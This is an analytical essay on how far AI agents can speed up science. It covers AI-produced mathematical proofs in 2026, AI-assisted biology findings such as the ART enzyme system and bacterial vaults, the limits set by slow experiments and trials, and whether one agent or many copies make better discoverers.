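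Woit's objection and the committee's finding are partly compatible, because the theorem can be true and about Yang–Mills theory without counting as half of the prize problem. His objection to OpenAI's further claim of a "unified completion of the Standard Model" of particle physics is harder to answer. Woit notes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the theory in question has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass.

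The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacle but was very complicated, and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. On Witten's account, the work needed more people with the same expertise and enough patience, which goes against the assumption that divided knowledge is what limits discovery. He sees no similar foundation for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

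### November

On 6 November the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on problems without a special structure. David Turturean built a system around an Anthropic model, gave it the problem and checked the results, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026). The model found a complete proof on the third day. The proof extended earlier work in the same area, and its main step used determinants, a tool from linear algebra, to pair up strings of 0s and 1s.

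Alpöge then announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Anthropic's Claude. In a letter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had been trying to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The argument combines a method that proves a simpler version of the hypothesis with Fourier analysis and a technique from another part of number theory. If his account is accurate, breadth within mathematics mattered a lot, but Alpöge chose the problem and found the starting point. Mowshowitz writes that the Lean community has verified the proof.

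The strongest hint of a cascade comes from 23 and 24 November. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 47-year-old conjecture that certain easily described algebraic expressions cannot be calculated efficiently. The next day OpenAI published nine more papers. One claims that the work of multiplying two n × n matrices can grow as slowly as n^2.25, but no more slowly. Doubling n would then multiply the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in school. Another claims to beat the fast Fourier transform, which phones and medical scanners use to process signals.

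*OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (Root.cz, 2026) reports that many of these results share one framework, based on the geometry of tensors (grids of numbers with more than two dimensions). A cascade would need general mathematical tools, and the article suggests that AI is now creating them as well as solving single problems.

But the results may share a framework because one good idea had several applications and a company published them together. In that case, the results would stop when the applications ran out. The speed figures are also theoretical. They describe what happens as problems become ever larger, so an algorithm can be better by that measure and still run more slowly on any existing computer.

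By early December, the main results had reached very different stages:

| Result | Checks so far | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Nine mathematicians read the proof | Nothing in the original conjecture |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Lean | Whether every step in the paper is right |
| The 722 manuscripts | Lean, for many of them | Errors in the rest |
| Local smoothing and Kakeya | OpenAI released the proof for experts to examine | An independent verdict |
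| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lean, for a slightly weaker bound | The independent review |
| Yang–Mills existence | Lean, and the committee's comparison | The mass gap, and whether the result meets the prize's terms |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean, according to Mowshowitz | How well people understand the proof |
| VP ≠ VNP | Lean, with three independent checkers for Anthropic's version | A full review by mathematicians |

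### A theory of gravity and an unsigned sketchbook

Theoretical physics also needs no laboratory, at least at first. On 25 November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity, the unsolved problem of combining Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics. He had worked extensively with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens of computing that OpenAI provided. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that he claims to get finite answers where calculations usually give infinities, though only for empty space. He also claims to recover the known formula for black hole entropy, and Einstein's equations at low energies.

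The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems the AI had introduced, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised the persistence behind the work. IO+ also says that Woit called it a "publicity stunt", the phrase he used for the Yang–Mills announcement.

The preprint should count for very little so far. Recovering known formulas is a basic requirement that many theories can be built to meet. Even a perfect Lean proof would show only that the theory's conclusions follow from its assumptions, not that nature obeys them.

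A much smaller discovery in the same article fits the scenario better. The historian Mark Humphries asked GPT-6.2 Astra who had drawn an unsigned sketchbook from 1808, now in a library at Yale. It shows a common route from Montreal to Fort William, so the journey alone didn't identify the artist. The model proposed a French aristocrat and located his travel journal through a citation in a 2014 doctoral dissertation. Humphries confirmed the match from the handwriting and the descriptions of the journey. This is another case of Swanson's undiscovered public knowledge, since the clues were in separate places until the model put them together. The find is useful, but it probably won't make the next unsigned sketchbook easier to identify.

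### Proof digestion

The mathematician Terence Tao uses the term "proof digestion" for the work that remains after a proof has passed its checks. People have to find the ideas that made it succeed, simplify them and learn what else they are good for. Until then, other mathematicians know the result but don't have a method they can reuse.

Mathematicians had hoped that a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would bring better tools for understanding turbulence and lift. But James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his research, said "the paper is not written for humans" and needed serious rewriting before it could help the field.

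People have started explaining other results. By late November, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026), by a blogger with a doctorate in physics, was outlining that argument for general readers. Quanta Magazine reports that after Alpöge announced another result in a confusing write-up, the mathematician Phillip Engel wrote a note that streamlined it. AI can also help explain results. Woit says that within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills Lean code, other groups were using agents to write explanations from it. OpenAI's panel of mathematical advisers has recommended that AI companies pay for experts to analyse their results.

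An enthusiast might say that people don't need to digest an agent's proof, because another agent can use it directly. OpenAI's agents did something like this when they received the Euler solution before tackling Navier–Stokes. That is the clearest case in the 2026 record of one AI discovery feeding into another. People chose the order of the problems and passed the solution along, but software could presumably do both.

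Even so, a long list of solved problems doesn't show that each discovery is speeding up the next. OpenAI began training a much stronger model on 28 August, and its biggest results came afterwards. A better model would produce many proofs quickly whether or not any proof helped with the next. A test for a cascade would compare how quickly the same model solves later problems with and without access to earlier results. OpenAI could do this with Navier–Stokes by running the same agents for another 88 hours without the Euler proof.

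## How far do experiments limit the pace of discovery?

OpenAI could repeat its Navier–Stokes run in under four days, but nobody can rerun a five-year cancer trial that quickly. Most of science lies between these two cases, and much of the disagreement about how far a human-complete agent could speed up science is about this middle range.

### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience and accepts that experiments are slow, though he isn't a neutral forecaster, because he heads Anthropic, which sells AI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, more pilots hardly help. He suggests treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and what else the task needs.

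Discovery in biology takes more than intelligence. Cells grow and chemicals react at their own speed, so an experiment can take days or weeks in a dish, months in animals and years in people. Good data are scarce because thousands of other things happen in a cell alongside the effect a biologist wants to measure. The body is also so complicated that changing one part predictably is hard. Laws, regulators and people's habits slow progress further, and no amount of intelligence can get around the laws of physics.

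Amodei nevertheless expects powerful AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks a small number of discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that biologists make roughly one of them a year. Many are tools for measuring living things or altering them precisely. One example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method adapted from a bacterial defence against viruses. Amodei believes such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

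He gives several reasons. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than lucky searching. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Successful projects were often small and nobody had thought them promising, so a lack of money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. And because many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, researchers could work on many at once.

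The CRISPR example is only partly convincing, because scientists spent some of those 25 years on experiments to find out what the system does in bacteria. Without those experiments, nobody would have known that it could cut DNA at a chosen place. A scientist's repeated success may also have another explanation, since one famous discovery brings more money, better equipment and more good students.

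The figure of 100 years of progress in ten also depends heavily on Amodei's view that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries. That seems plausible for laboratory work that uses the new tools, but less so for trials in patients. If the major discoveries accounted for exactly half of progress and came ten times as fast, while the other half continued at its old pace, progress as a whole would be 5.5 times faster (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1). Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress.

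Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold increase in the pace of discovery, because experiments have an unavoidable delay and people need several rounds of them to learn what they can't deduce. If a round takes two months, there is time for only six in a year and 60 in ten years, even if each round runs thousands of experiments side by side. This explains why he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although 100 years in one would need no greater average speed.

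In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei repeated his definition of powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The human-complete agent in the scenario doesn't need to be that capable. He also repeated that powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further. By September he was predicting "profound progress in the near future" on ancient diseases to the United Nations Security Council, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that he has also said AI-powered biology is on an "exponential trend".

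Whether discovery can grow exponentially depends on what you count. AI could easily double the number of interesting genes it finds in a database every few months, but the number of treatments that have passed a trial can grow only as fast as people run trials.

### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading everything published on the subject and thinking about it, and that people will have to do many experiments, get contradictory results and then do more. He says that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

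This last claim goes too far, because old measurements often contain things nobody has noticed. Swanson found his link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome in published papers. But the link was only a hypothesis until somebody gave fish oil to patients.

Kelly gives two reasons to doubt that the agent could speed up discovery by running its experiments in simulation. First, a simulation can run faster than the real thing only if it leaves something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body itself. Second, somebody has to check the simulation against reality, which takes as long as the real process does.

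A model can often leave out details without harm. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead with a model that ignores nearly everything about the Moon except its motion. But in biology, people often don't know which details they can ignore, and may learn that they left out an important one only when a drug that worked in the model fails in a patient.

Checking that a short test predicts long-term results is harder than devising the test. If engineers had a six-month test meant to predict how much scar tissue would form around an implant over ten years, they could check it against records from older devices, provided hospitals kept good records and the new device was similar enough. For a device unlike any before it, they would have to wait for its own long-term results.

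Kelly and Amodei disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Kelly mainly attacks the idea of instant progress, which Amodei also rejects, writing that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". And Kelly expects AI to accelerate discovery significantly, partly because it will ask questions that no human would. Neither settles how many experiments a very capable system would need, or how many of the slow ones it could replace with quick ones.

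Some people think even Amodei makes too much of physical limits. One commenter on LessWrong's copy of his essay doubts that anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks he discusses can't be sped up or avoided, since AI could put much more intellectual work into them than civilisation has ever put into any topic. Another thinks experiments could go at least ten times faster if AI used human-like robots instead of working through people. Robots probably could speed up steps such as moving liquids and setting up equipment, but they would not make cells divide any sooner, so how much they helped would depend on how much of the experiment is waiting.

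### The arithmetic of a faster project

A formula shows how much a project gains when only the thinking becomes faster. Let s be the share of the project's time that people spend thinking, and let k be how many times faster the thinking becomes. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much faster a program will run if they improve one part of it.

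A hypothetical ten-year project might involve four years of reading, planning and analysis and six years of experiments, so s is 0.4. If an agent thinks 100 times faster (k = 100), the four years shrink to about two weeks. But the experiments still take six years, so the project runs only 1.66 times faster. Instantaneous thinking would raise this to just 1.67.

If the agent also halves the time the experiments take, perhaps by running them overnight and in a better order, the project takes about three years, which is 3.3 times faster. To reach Amodei's factor of ten, the agent would have to cut the experiments from six years to a little under one.

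The formula fairly describes a system that only analyses data. Amodei says he means a "virtual biologist" that also designs experiments, directs people or robots to run them, and invents new ways of measuring. Such a system would change both terms of the formula, because a well-chosen experiment can replace several badly chosen ones. It could also skip experiments whose results it already knew, just as a chemist who knows that a polymer will crack can skip a year-long test.

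### More drugs from the same trials

A field can also produce more without shortening any of its projects. Suppose a company can run ten drug trials at a time, each trial takes six years, and one drug in ten works. The company gets one new drug every six years. If an agent chooses better candidates, so that three in ten work, the company gets three new drugs in the same six years.

The gain can be much larger when good candidates are very rare. DeBardeleben imagines a campaign in which teams of agents look for a material that can survive an extreme environment. They generate 10,000 possible compositions and use simulations to cut these to 40. The programme chooses six to make, but the instrument schedule has room for only two.

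Suppose that one composition in 1,000 would in fact survive. Testing two at random would yield 0.002 successes on average, or one success in 500 such campaigns. If the agents choose so well that each of their final two has a one in four chance, the average is 0.5, or one success in every two campaigns. They have made the instrument 250 times as productive without changing anything about it. (Both success rates are invented. The second would require very accurate simulations.)

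Better selection is probably the best answer to the claim that slow experiments must mean slow science, but it doesn't remove the initial wait. The company with three successful drugs still gets them after six years, so patients could see no change for six years before a burst of new medicines. The wait matters even more when one discovery depends on another, because the second team can't start until the first has its result.

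### Four scarcities

DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, uses his campaign to argue that if AI made scientific reasoning abundant, selection, physical access, validation and institutional choice would become scarce by comparison.

Selection means deciding which questions and candidates to pursue. The agents have to choose which simulations to run, and the programme has to choose which materials to make. Ranking candidates one at a time can go badly wrong if every ranking relies on the same mistaken assumption. For instance, if the simulations are wrong about how heat affects a certain kind of bond, all 40 shortlisted materials may be worthless. DeBardeleben recommends reserving some capacity for experiments that could disprove the main assumptions.

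Besides time on an instrument, physical access may require someone to prepare the specimen and the facility to complete a safety review before anyone can switch the instrument on. Validation begins after the measurement, when scientists work out which claims it supports. To do this, they need to know how the material was processed and whether the instrument was properly calibrated. Even if a model can write a detailed answer in seconds, the measurements behind it may take weeks.

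Institutional choice involves setting priorities and taking responsibility. The leader of the materials campaign may have to choose between the candidate that would teach scientists the most and the one that matters most to an urgent project. An agent can analyse the options, but DeBardeleben argues that a person or institution must take responsibility for the risk.

Some of these four limits are firmer than others. Selection is largely reasoning, and an agent with expert command of every relevant field should be very good at it. Much of validation is reasoning too. Physical access is a firmer limit, because a facility can hold only so many experiments and building another takes years. Institutional choice is slow mainly because people have decided it should be, so they could speed it up if they accepted more risk or trusted the agent more.

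DeBardeleben concludes that laboratories with rare facilities become more valuable as reasoning gets cheaper, a conclusion that suits his employer. The materials campaign he describes is hypothetical. Real projects from 2026 give some idea of where research stalls.

### AI in the biology laboratory

Google's Co-Scientist uses several copies of the Gemini model to propose, debate and improve hypotheses. Researchers tried using it to find new uses for existing drugs, identify new drug targets, and explain how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. They then tested some of its proposals in the laboratory. According to DeBardeleben, human experts chose which ones to test.

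In the work on resistance, the system had to explain how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria. Its leading suggestion was that they use tails from a variety of viruses to help them get into new hosts. A team at Imperial College London had already confirmed this in experiments but had not published it. The match shows that the system can produce a hypothesis worth testing, but not how much time it would have saved, because the experiments came first.

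OpenAI's work with GPT-Rosalind on a CRISPR atlas of the mouse brain, the gene-disruption project that Noah Smith praises, also began after the experiments were finished. The agents may have saved months of analysis between rounds of experiments, but they didn't shorten the experiments.

Anthropic went further and built its own laboratory. The company formed a biology group in the spring of 2026 and announced its first discovery on 23 September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The group had asked its Claude models to search public databases for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. RNA is a molecule similar to DNA that carries genetic instructions. Biologists use reverse transcriptases in many laboratory methods.

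Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 agents spent 21 hours examining more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases. They narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20 and wrote a report on each. While reading raw DNA sequences, one agent noticed an unusual pattern of repeats beside one of the enzymes. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for any earlier description of the pattern.

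The pattern belongs to a group of giant viruses that infect bacteria. Next to the reverse transcriptase gene are a gene for a protein nobody understands and a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call the system ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They explain that ordinary search programs sort genes by features people have listed in advance, and so miss unlisted oddities. A human expert would notice such oddities but can't read billions of sequences. An agent can read that many and still notice the oddities, and this is the project's best evidence that AI removed a real limit on discovery.

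The laboratory results are more modest. During infection, the virus copies the repeats into a series of separate RNAs. In CRISPR, similar RNAs guide an enzyme to the place it cuts, so ART might also be programmable, but nobody knows what it does. Amodei told the Security Council that ART "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism", but called the finding preliminary. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing. No independent experts had reviewed the preprint when Anthropic released it.

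Anthropic says its scientists contributed the initial instructions and all of the laboratory work, while the agents decided for themselves which leads to follow.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how original the discovery is. He told The Irish Times (*Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that his group had studied these enzymes for four years and had identified the associated RNAs more than a year earlier. The group had not published its findings, but it had given Claude key results while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on those results.

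Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. Outsiders can't check the statement about training. Even if it is correct, Mestre's account suggests that the discovery was within reach of a small group of specialists. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that his group also used the same data, from a 2022 experiment, that Anthropic says its AI found by itself. So the agents didn't have to wait for an experiment to get at least part of their evidence, because someone else had done it four years earlier.

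ART is now at roughly the stage CRISPR was at when biologists first noticed strange repeats in bacterial DNA. If Amodei is right that most of the following 25 years were wasted, a well-funded laboratory with Claude's help should be able to find out fairly quickly what ART does. The attempt would test his argument much better than the original search did.

In November, Anthropic announced a second discovery that shows more clearly how candidates fare in the laboratory. It concerns vaults, which are hollow, barrel-shaped protein structures found in human cells, sometimes by the thousand. They were discovered in 1986, and nobody yet knows what they are for. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used Claude to search 15 billion proteins for relatives of the main vault protein. They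 found relatives in 29 large groups of bacteria, in four groups of archaea (another kind of single-celled organism) and in viruses that infect bacteria.

The researchers put genes for the candidates into the bacterium *E. coli*. Fifteen produced protein that they could purify, and seven of those formed particles resembling vaults. They also worked out the three-dimensional structure of one of these particles. That particle has 96 copies of the protein, compared with 78 in a human vault, and is shaped more like an egg than a lemon.

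Seven out of 15 is a good result for such an unusual search. But Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas told Science that the search result was unsurprising, since earlier research had pointed to vault proteins in bacteria. He thought the real advance was showing in the laboratory that the particles form. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, said it was hard to tell how much of the credit belonged to Claude rather than to Anthropic's enormous resources. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes had useless ideas. Nobody knows yet what vaults do.

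AI can also design new proteins instead of searching for natural ones. In August, *Claude adds protein design to its resume* (Mink, 2026) reported that Claude had carried out an early step of drug discovery on its own and that the results had held up in the laboratory. Getting from there to a treatment still takes a long time, most of it spent on tests in animals and people.

### How long must a clinical trial take?

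Drug trials are slow partly because of regulation, but Amodei thinks much of the delay comes from having to evaluate drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so investigators need a very large study to tell whether it does more good than harm.

A more effective drug can be tested in a smaller trial, which is easier to fill. By a common rule of thumb, a simple trial needs about 16/d² patients in each of its two groups, where d is the drug's average effect divided by the typical variation between patients. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 therefore needs about 400 patients per group, while a strong one with a d of 0.8 needs only about 25.

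An effective treatment doesn't always make the trial shorter. Amodei points to the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months and which he thinks could arguably have been approved in about two. Those vaccines worked well, but it also helped that many volunteers would catch the disease within weeks. A drug against ageing could work very well and still take decades to show its full effect. Amodei recognises this, and hopes for better animal models, cell models or simulations that predict what will happen in people. These would have to pass the kind of check that Kelly describes.

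Clinical results for drugs designed with AI are promising but still limited. For example, Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients in China took a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could forcefully breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

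That difference is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Pulmonary fibrosis develops over years, so 12 weeks can't show whether patients live longer. Investigators need a larger and longer trial to find out, as they would for a drug a person had designed.

Isomorphic Labs, a company that grew out of Google DeepMind, uses a successor to the protein-structure program AlphaFold to design treatments for cancer and other diseases. The Economist reports that the company has 17 candidate molecules in development, which shows that AI can help produce drug candidates. Nobody yet knows how many of the 17 will work in patients, and faster computers would not let us find out much sooner.

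### What simulations and robots can replace

An automated laboratory combines robots with a program that chooses the next experiment based on the results of the last. In 2020, chemists at the University of Liverpool reported that a mobile robot had carried out 688 experiments in eight days. It searched for mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water, and could vary ten things about each mixture. The best mixtures it found were six times as active as the ones it started with.

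The robot could run repetitive tests through the night, and its program could search without trying every combination. But people had chosen the ingredients and built the workstations, and the reaction was quick enough to test many times a day. If each test had taken a month, the robot would have spent most of its time waiting. It could still have run many tests at once, but it could have used the results of one set to choose the next only a dozen times a year.

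DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to help most where people can standardise the samples, methods and instruments. Laboratory biology is moving towards automation. People still carry out all the experiments at Anthropic's laboratory, but The Insider reports that the company is studying whether AI can control laboratory robots with little human involvement. Experiments that depend on skills nobody has written down will be harder to automate.

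Simulations and robots replace different parts of the work, and some waiting remains in every case:

| Task | What a simulation can do | What automation can do | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a better catalyst | Rule out poor mixtures | Test dozens of mixtures a day | Checking that the best one lasts in use |
| Test a drug on cells | Suggest which molecules to try | Grow and measure many cultures at once | The cells' own growth |
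| Show that an implant lasts ten years | Predict wear from known physics | Age the material quickly with heat | The response of patients' bodies |
| Study a new particle | Work out what signal to look for | Sort through the collisions | Building the collider and collecting data |
| Study an exploding star | Predict its light | Point a telescope at it within minutes | Waiting for a star to explode |

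Better software helps astronomers but doesn't give them control over the experiment. Héloïse Stevance, a physicist at Oxford University, told The Economist that training an AI supernova detector took just 15,000 examples and her laptop. Such a detector can help astronomers catch explosions they would otherwise miss. But they can't make a particular star explode, and if no telescope was watching when one did, an agent may never be able to recover the missed observation.

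Scarce facilities are a different problem, because money can make them less scarce. An accelerator has a fixed number of beam hours each year, and a telescope has a fixed number of nights. If agents propose 100 times as many good experiments, choosing carefully among them will get more out of each hour, but most of the proposals will have to wait. Governments could fund more facilities, and the agents might help design them and make a persuasive case for the money, but people would still need years to build them.

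## Does it matter whether the discoverer is one agent or many?

The scenario has one agent, but some of the best-known results of 2026 came from large groups of agents. Anthropic used about 950 agents to search for unusual enzymes, and OpenAI used about 10,000 to solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

It is hard to say how many discoverers such a crowd contains, because its members are usually copies of one model. Copies have the same parameters, so they start with the same knowledge and habits of thought. They differ only in what each has read, tried and written down since it started work. Ten human experts would also differ in the knowledge and habits of thought they started with.

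A single agent can also become many. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Science, 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas describe an agent that divides a hard problem among copies of itself and then combines their results. A copy that gets stuck can divide its own part among further copies. A human-complete agent would presumably do this whenever it helped.

### The case for one agent

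Suppose four agents design the ten-year drug implant, one for each field, and send each other short reports. The chemist reports that the polymer lasts ten years but leaves out that it releases a little acid as it breaks down, since that hardly matters to a chemist. The physician knows that acid can inflame tissue, but never learns that the polymer releases any. A single agent that had done the chemistry itself would still have the acid in its notes when it considered scarring. It could also judge the design as a whole, and perhaps accept a weaker polymer because it is softer and causes less scarring.

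Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put this argument into mathematics. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C everything a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that a team writes from the same material. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The messages can't reveal more about the answer than the material they came from. An agent that has all the material could always write the same messages itself and answer from those, so in principle it need never do worse than the team.

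The theorem assumes that the single agent makes full use of all the information it has, and that the team has no sources the single agent lacks. Four agents that each read a different library could easily know more than one agent that had time for only one library.

Tran and Kiela also ran an experiment that compared one model working alone with five kinds of team, such as a planner that hands out steps to workers, or two debaters that criticise each other's answers. The questions required several facts in turn, and each team had the same total number of thinking tokens as the single agent, divided among its members. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent was right 41.8% of the time on average, and the best kind of team 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6% and 42.3%. Teams had a clear lead on average only at 100 tokens, which is too few for real reasoning.

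A team made up of a planner and workers also did better when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the input with random words, perhaps because working in separate steps helped filter out the nonsense. That exception may matter for science, where the literature contains many errors. But the agents had no tools and the questions had known answers, so the experiment is a better guide to how agents combine facts than to how they find new ones.

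### Work that divides, and work that doesn't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested a wider range of tasks, including web browsing, programming and financial analysis. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team design, and gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and computing.

The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which splits into fairly separate questions, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step limits the next, every team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Adding agents also tended to lower performance once a single agent could manage about 45% of a task. This suggests that teams may become less useful as models improve, though the models tested are now old.

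The enzyme search is easy to split among agents, because each can read its share of the 200,000 enzymes without knowing what the others have found. Designing the implant is more like the planning game. Once the chemist changes the polymer, the engineer's calculation about bending and the physician's about scarring are out of date.

Even when work can be divided among agents, coordinating them takes extra work. In the software projects that *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger groups. But a laboratory might gladly pay for the extra tokens to get an important answer sooner.

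### Criticism and independent errors

Many agents can work faster than one, and they can also pursue opposite ideas at the same time, as OpenAI's groups did with Navier–Stokes. A single agent could have tried both in turn, but it would have had to decide when to give up on the first. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) point out in *A Society of Researchers* that a planner in charge of everything has to know in advance which questions will be productive, and hardly anyone in research does. Perfect command of every field would only partly help an agent predict this.

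Other agents can also catch mistakes. If three reviewers each miss one error in ten, and they miss errors independently, only one error in a thousand gets past all of them. But if the reviewers are copies of one model, and half of the errors each one misses fall in a blind spot they all share, about one error in 20 gets past all three. That is 50 times as many, and adding another thousand copies would hardly reduce it.

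How a team checks its work matters too. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that teams whose members worked separately, with no one checking, amplified errors 17.2 times. A central coordinator that checked the work before combining it reduced the amplification to 4.4 times.

### A society inside one model

James Evans and Shi found that surprising research often comes from visiting outsiders. Evans and colleagues also think the idea of "a single, titanic mind" that improves itself until it surpasses everyone is "almost certainly wrong", because intelligence has always been social.

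Evans and colleagues argue that primates became more intelligent as their groups grew larger, and that language let each generation build on what the last had learned. Writing and bureaucracy then let institutions do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts, for example, had no idea what they did for the economy as a whole. Language models learned from the written record of all this, so Evans and colleagues expect the next step to be a vast society of people and AI agents, with institutions to settle their conflicts.

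The history is a weaker guide to machines because people needed institutions partly to get around the fact that nobody lives long enough or reads fast enough to know everything. The human-complete agent is by definition free of that limit. The better historical argument for having many agents is that they can disagree. Even an agent that has read every account can be wrong about what they mean, and may need someone else to point out the mistake.

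Evans and colleagues also cite evidence from inside AI models, in a study that two of the three co-wrote. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examined how models that reason step by step worked through 8,262 problems. Their reasoning contained questions and answers, changes in point of view and self-contradictions far more often than the output of ordinary models did. On one chemistry problem, a reasoning model interrupted its solution with the objection that it was dealing with a different molecule, while the ordinary model went straight on to a wrong answer.

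To test whether this internal argument improves reasoning, the researchers altered a small model's activity while it played an arithmetic game in which it had to, for instance, make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 (one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4). They strengthened a pattern of activity that normally accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". The model's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and it argued with itself more. Suppressing the pattern lowered accuracy to 23.8%. In another experiment, a small model rewarded only for correct, properly formatted answers began to question and contradict itself.

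This is good evidence that self-criticism helps small models with puzzles, but it less clearly counts against a single agent. The altered model also checked its answers more often, which should help whether or not it resembles a conversation. And if one model can usefully debate itself, a single agent can have some of the benefits of a society without sending messages. Kim, Lai and colleagues take no position on whether the model contains a group or merely imitates one. That matters less for the scenario than whether the voices disagree for good reasons, and voices from the same training may not.

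### Time is a river

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Artificial Hivemind* that mixing several models may add less variety than it seems to. They gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river.

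Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this overstates the problem. Two answers to the same request always look rather similar because they share a subject and a format. Even when two answers contained different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, although 80.5% of the answers about it in their own study still mentioned a river. Neither team asked people for metaphors, so we don't know whether people would have given more varied ones.

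Language models' research ideas may be more repetitive than their metaphors. Asaria and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a model generated 4,000 research ideas, of which only about 5%, or roughly 200, were not duplicates.

Copies of one agent would probably duplicate each other's work because they share the same training. If they have all learned to consider the same approach most promising, they will all try it first. People differ partly by accident. David Chapman, for example, happened to have taken a logic course that helped him with his planning problem. Copies of a human-complete agent would all know the logic, so none would need Chapman's luck, but they might all overlook its relevance for the same reason. Economists allow for duplicated work in their models of growth, and identical researchers would presumably duplicate more.

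These studies measured only how similar the ideas were, not whether mistakes were shared. But the same training could easily produce both. If every textbook in a model's training data contains the same mistake, asking another copy to check won't reveal it.

### What people have tried

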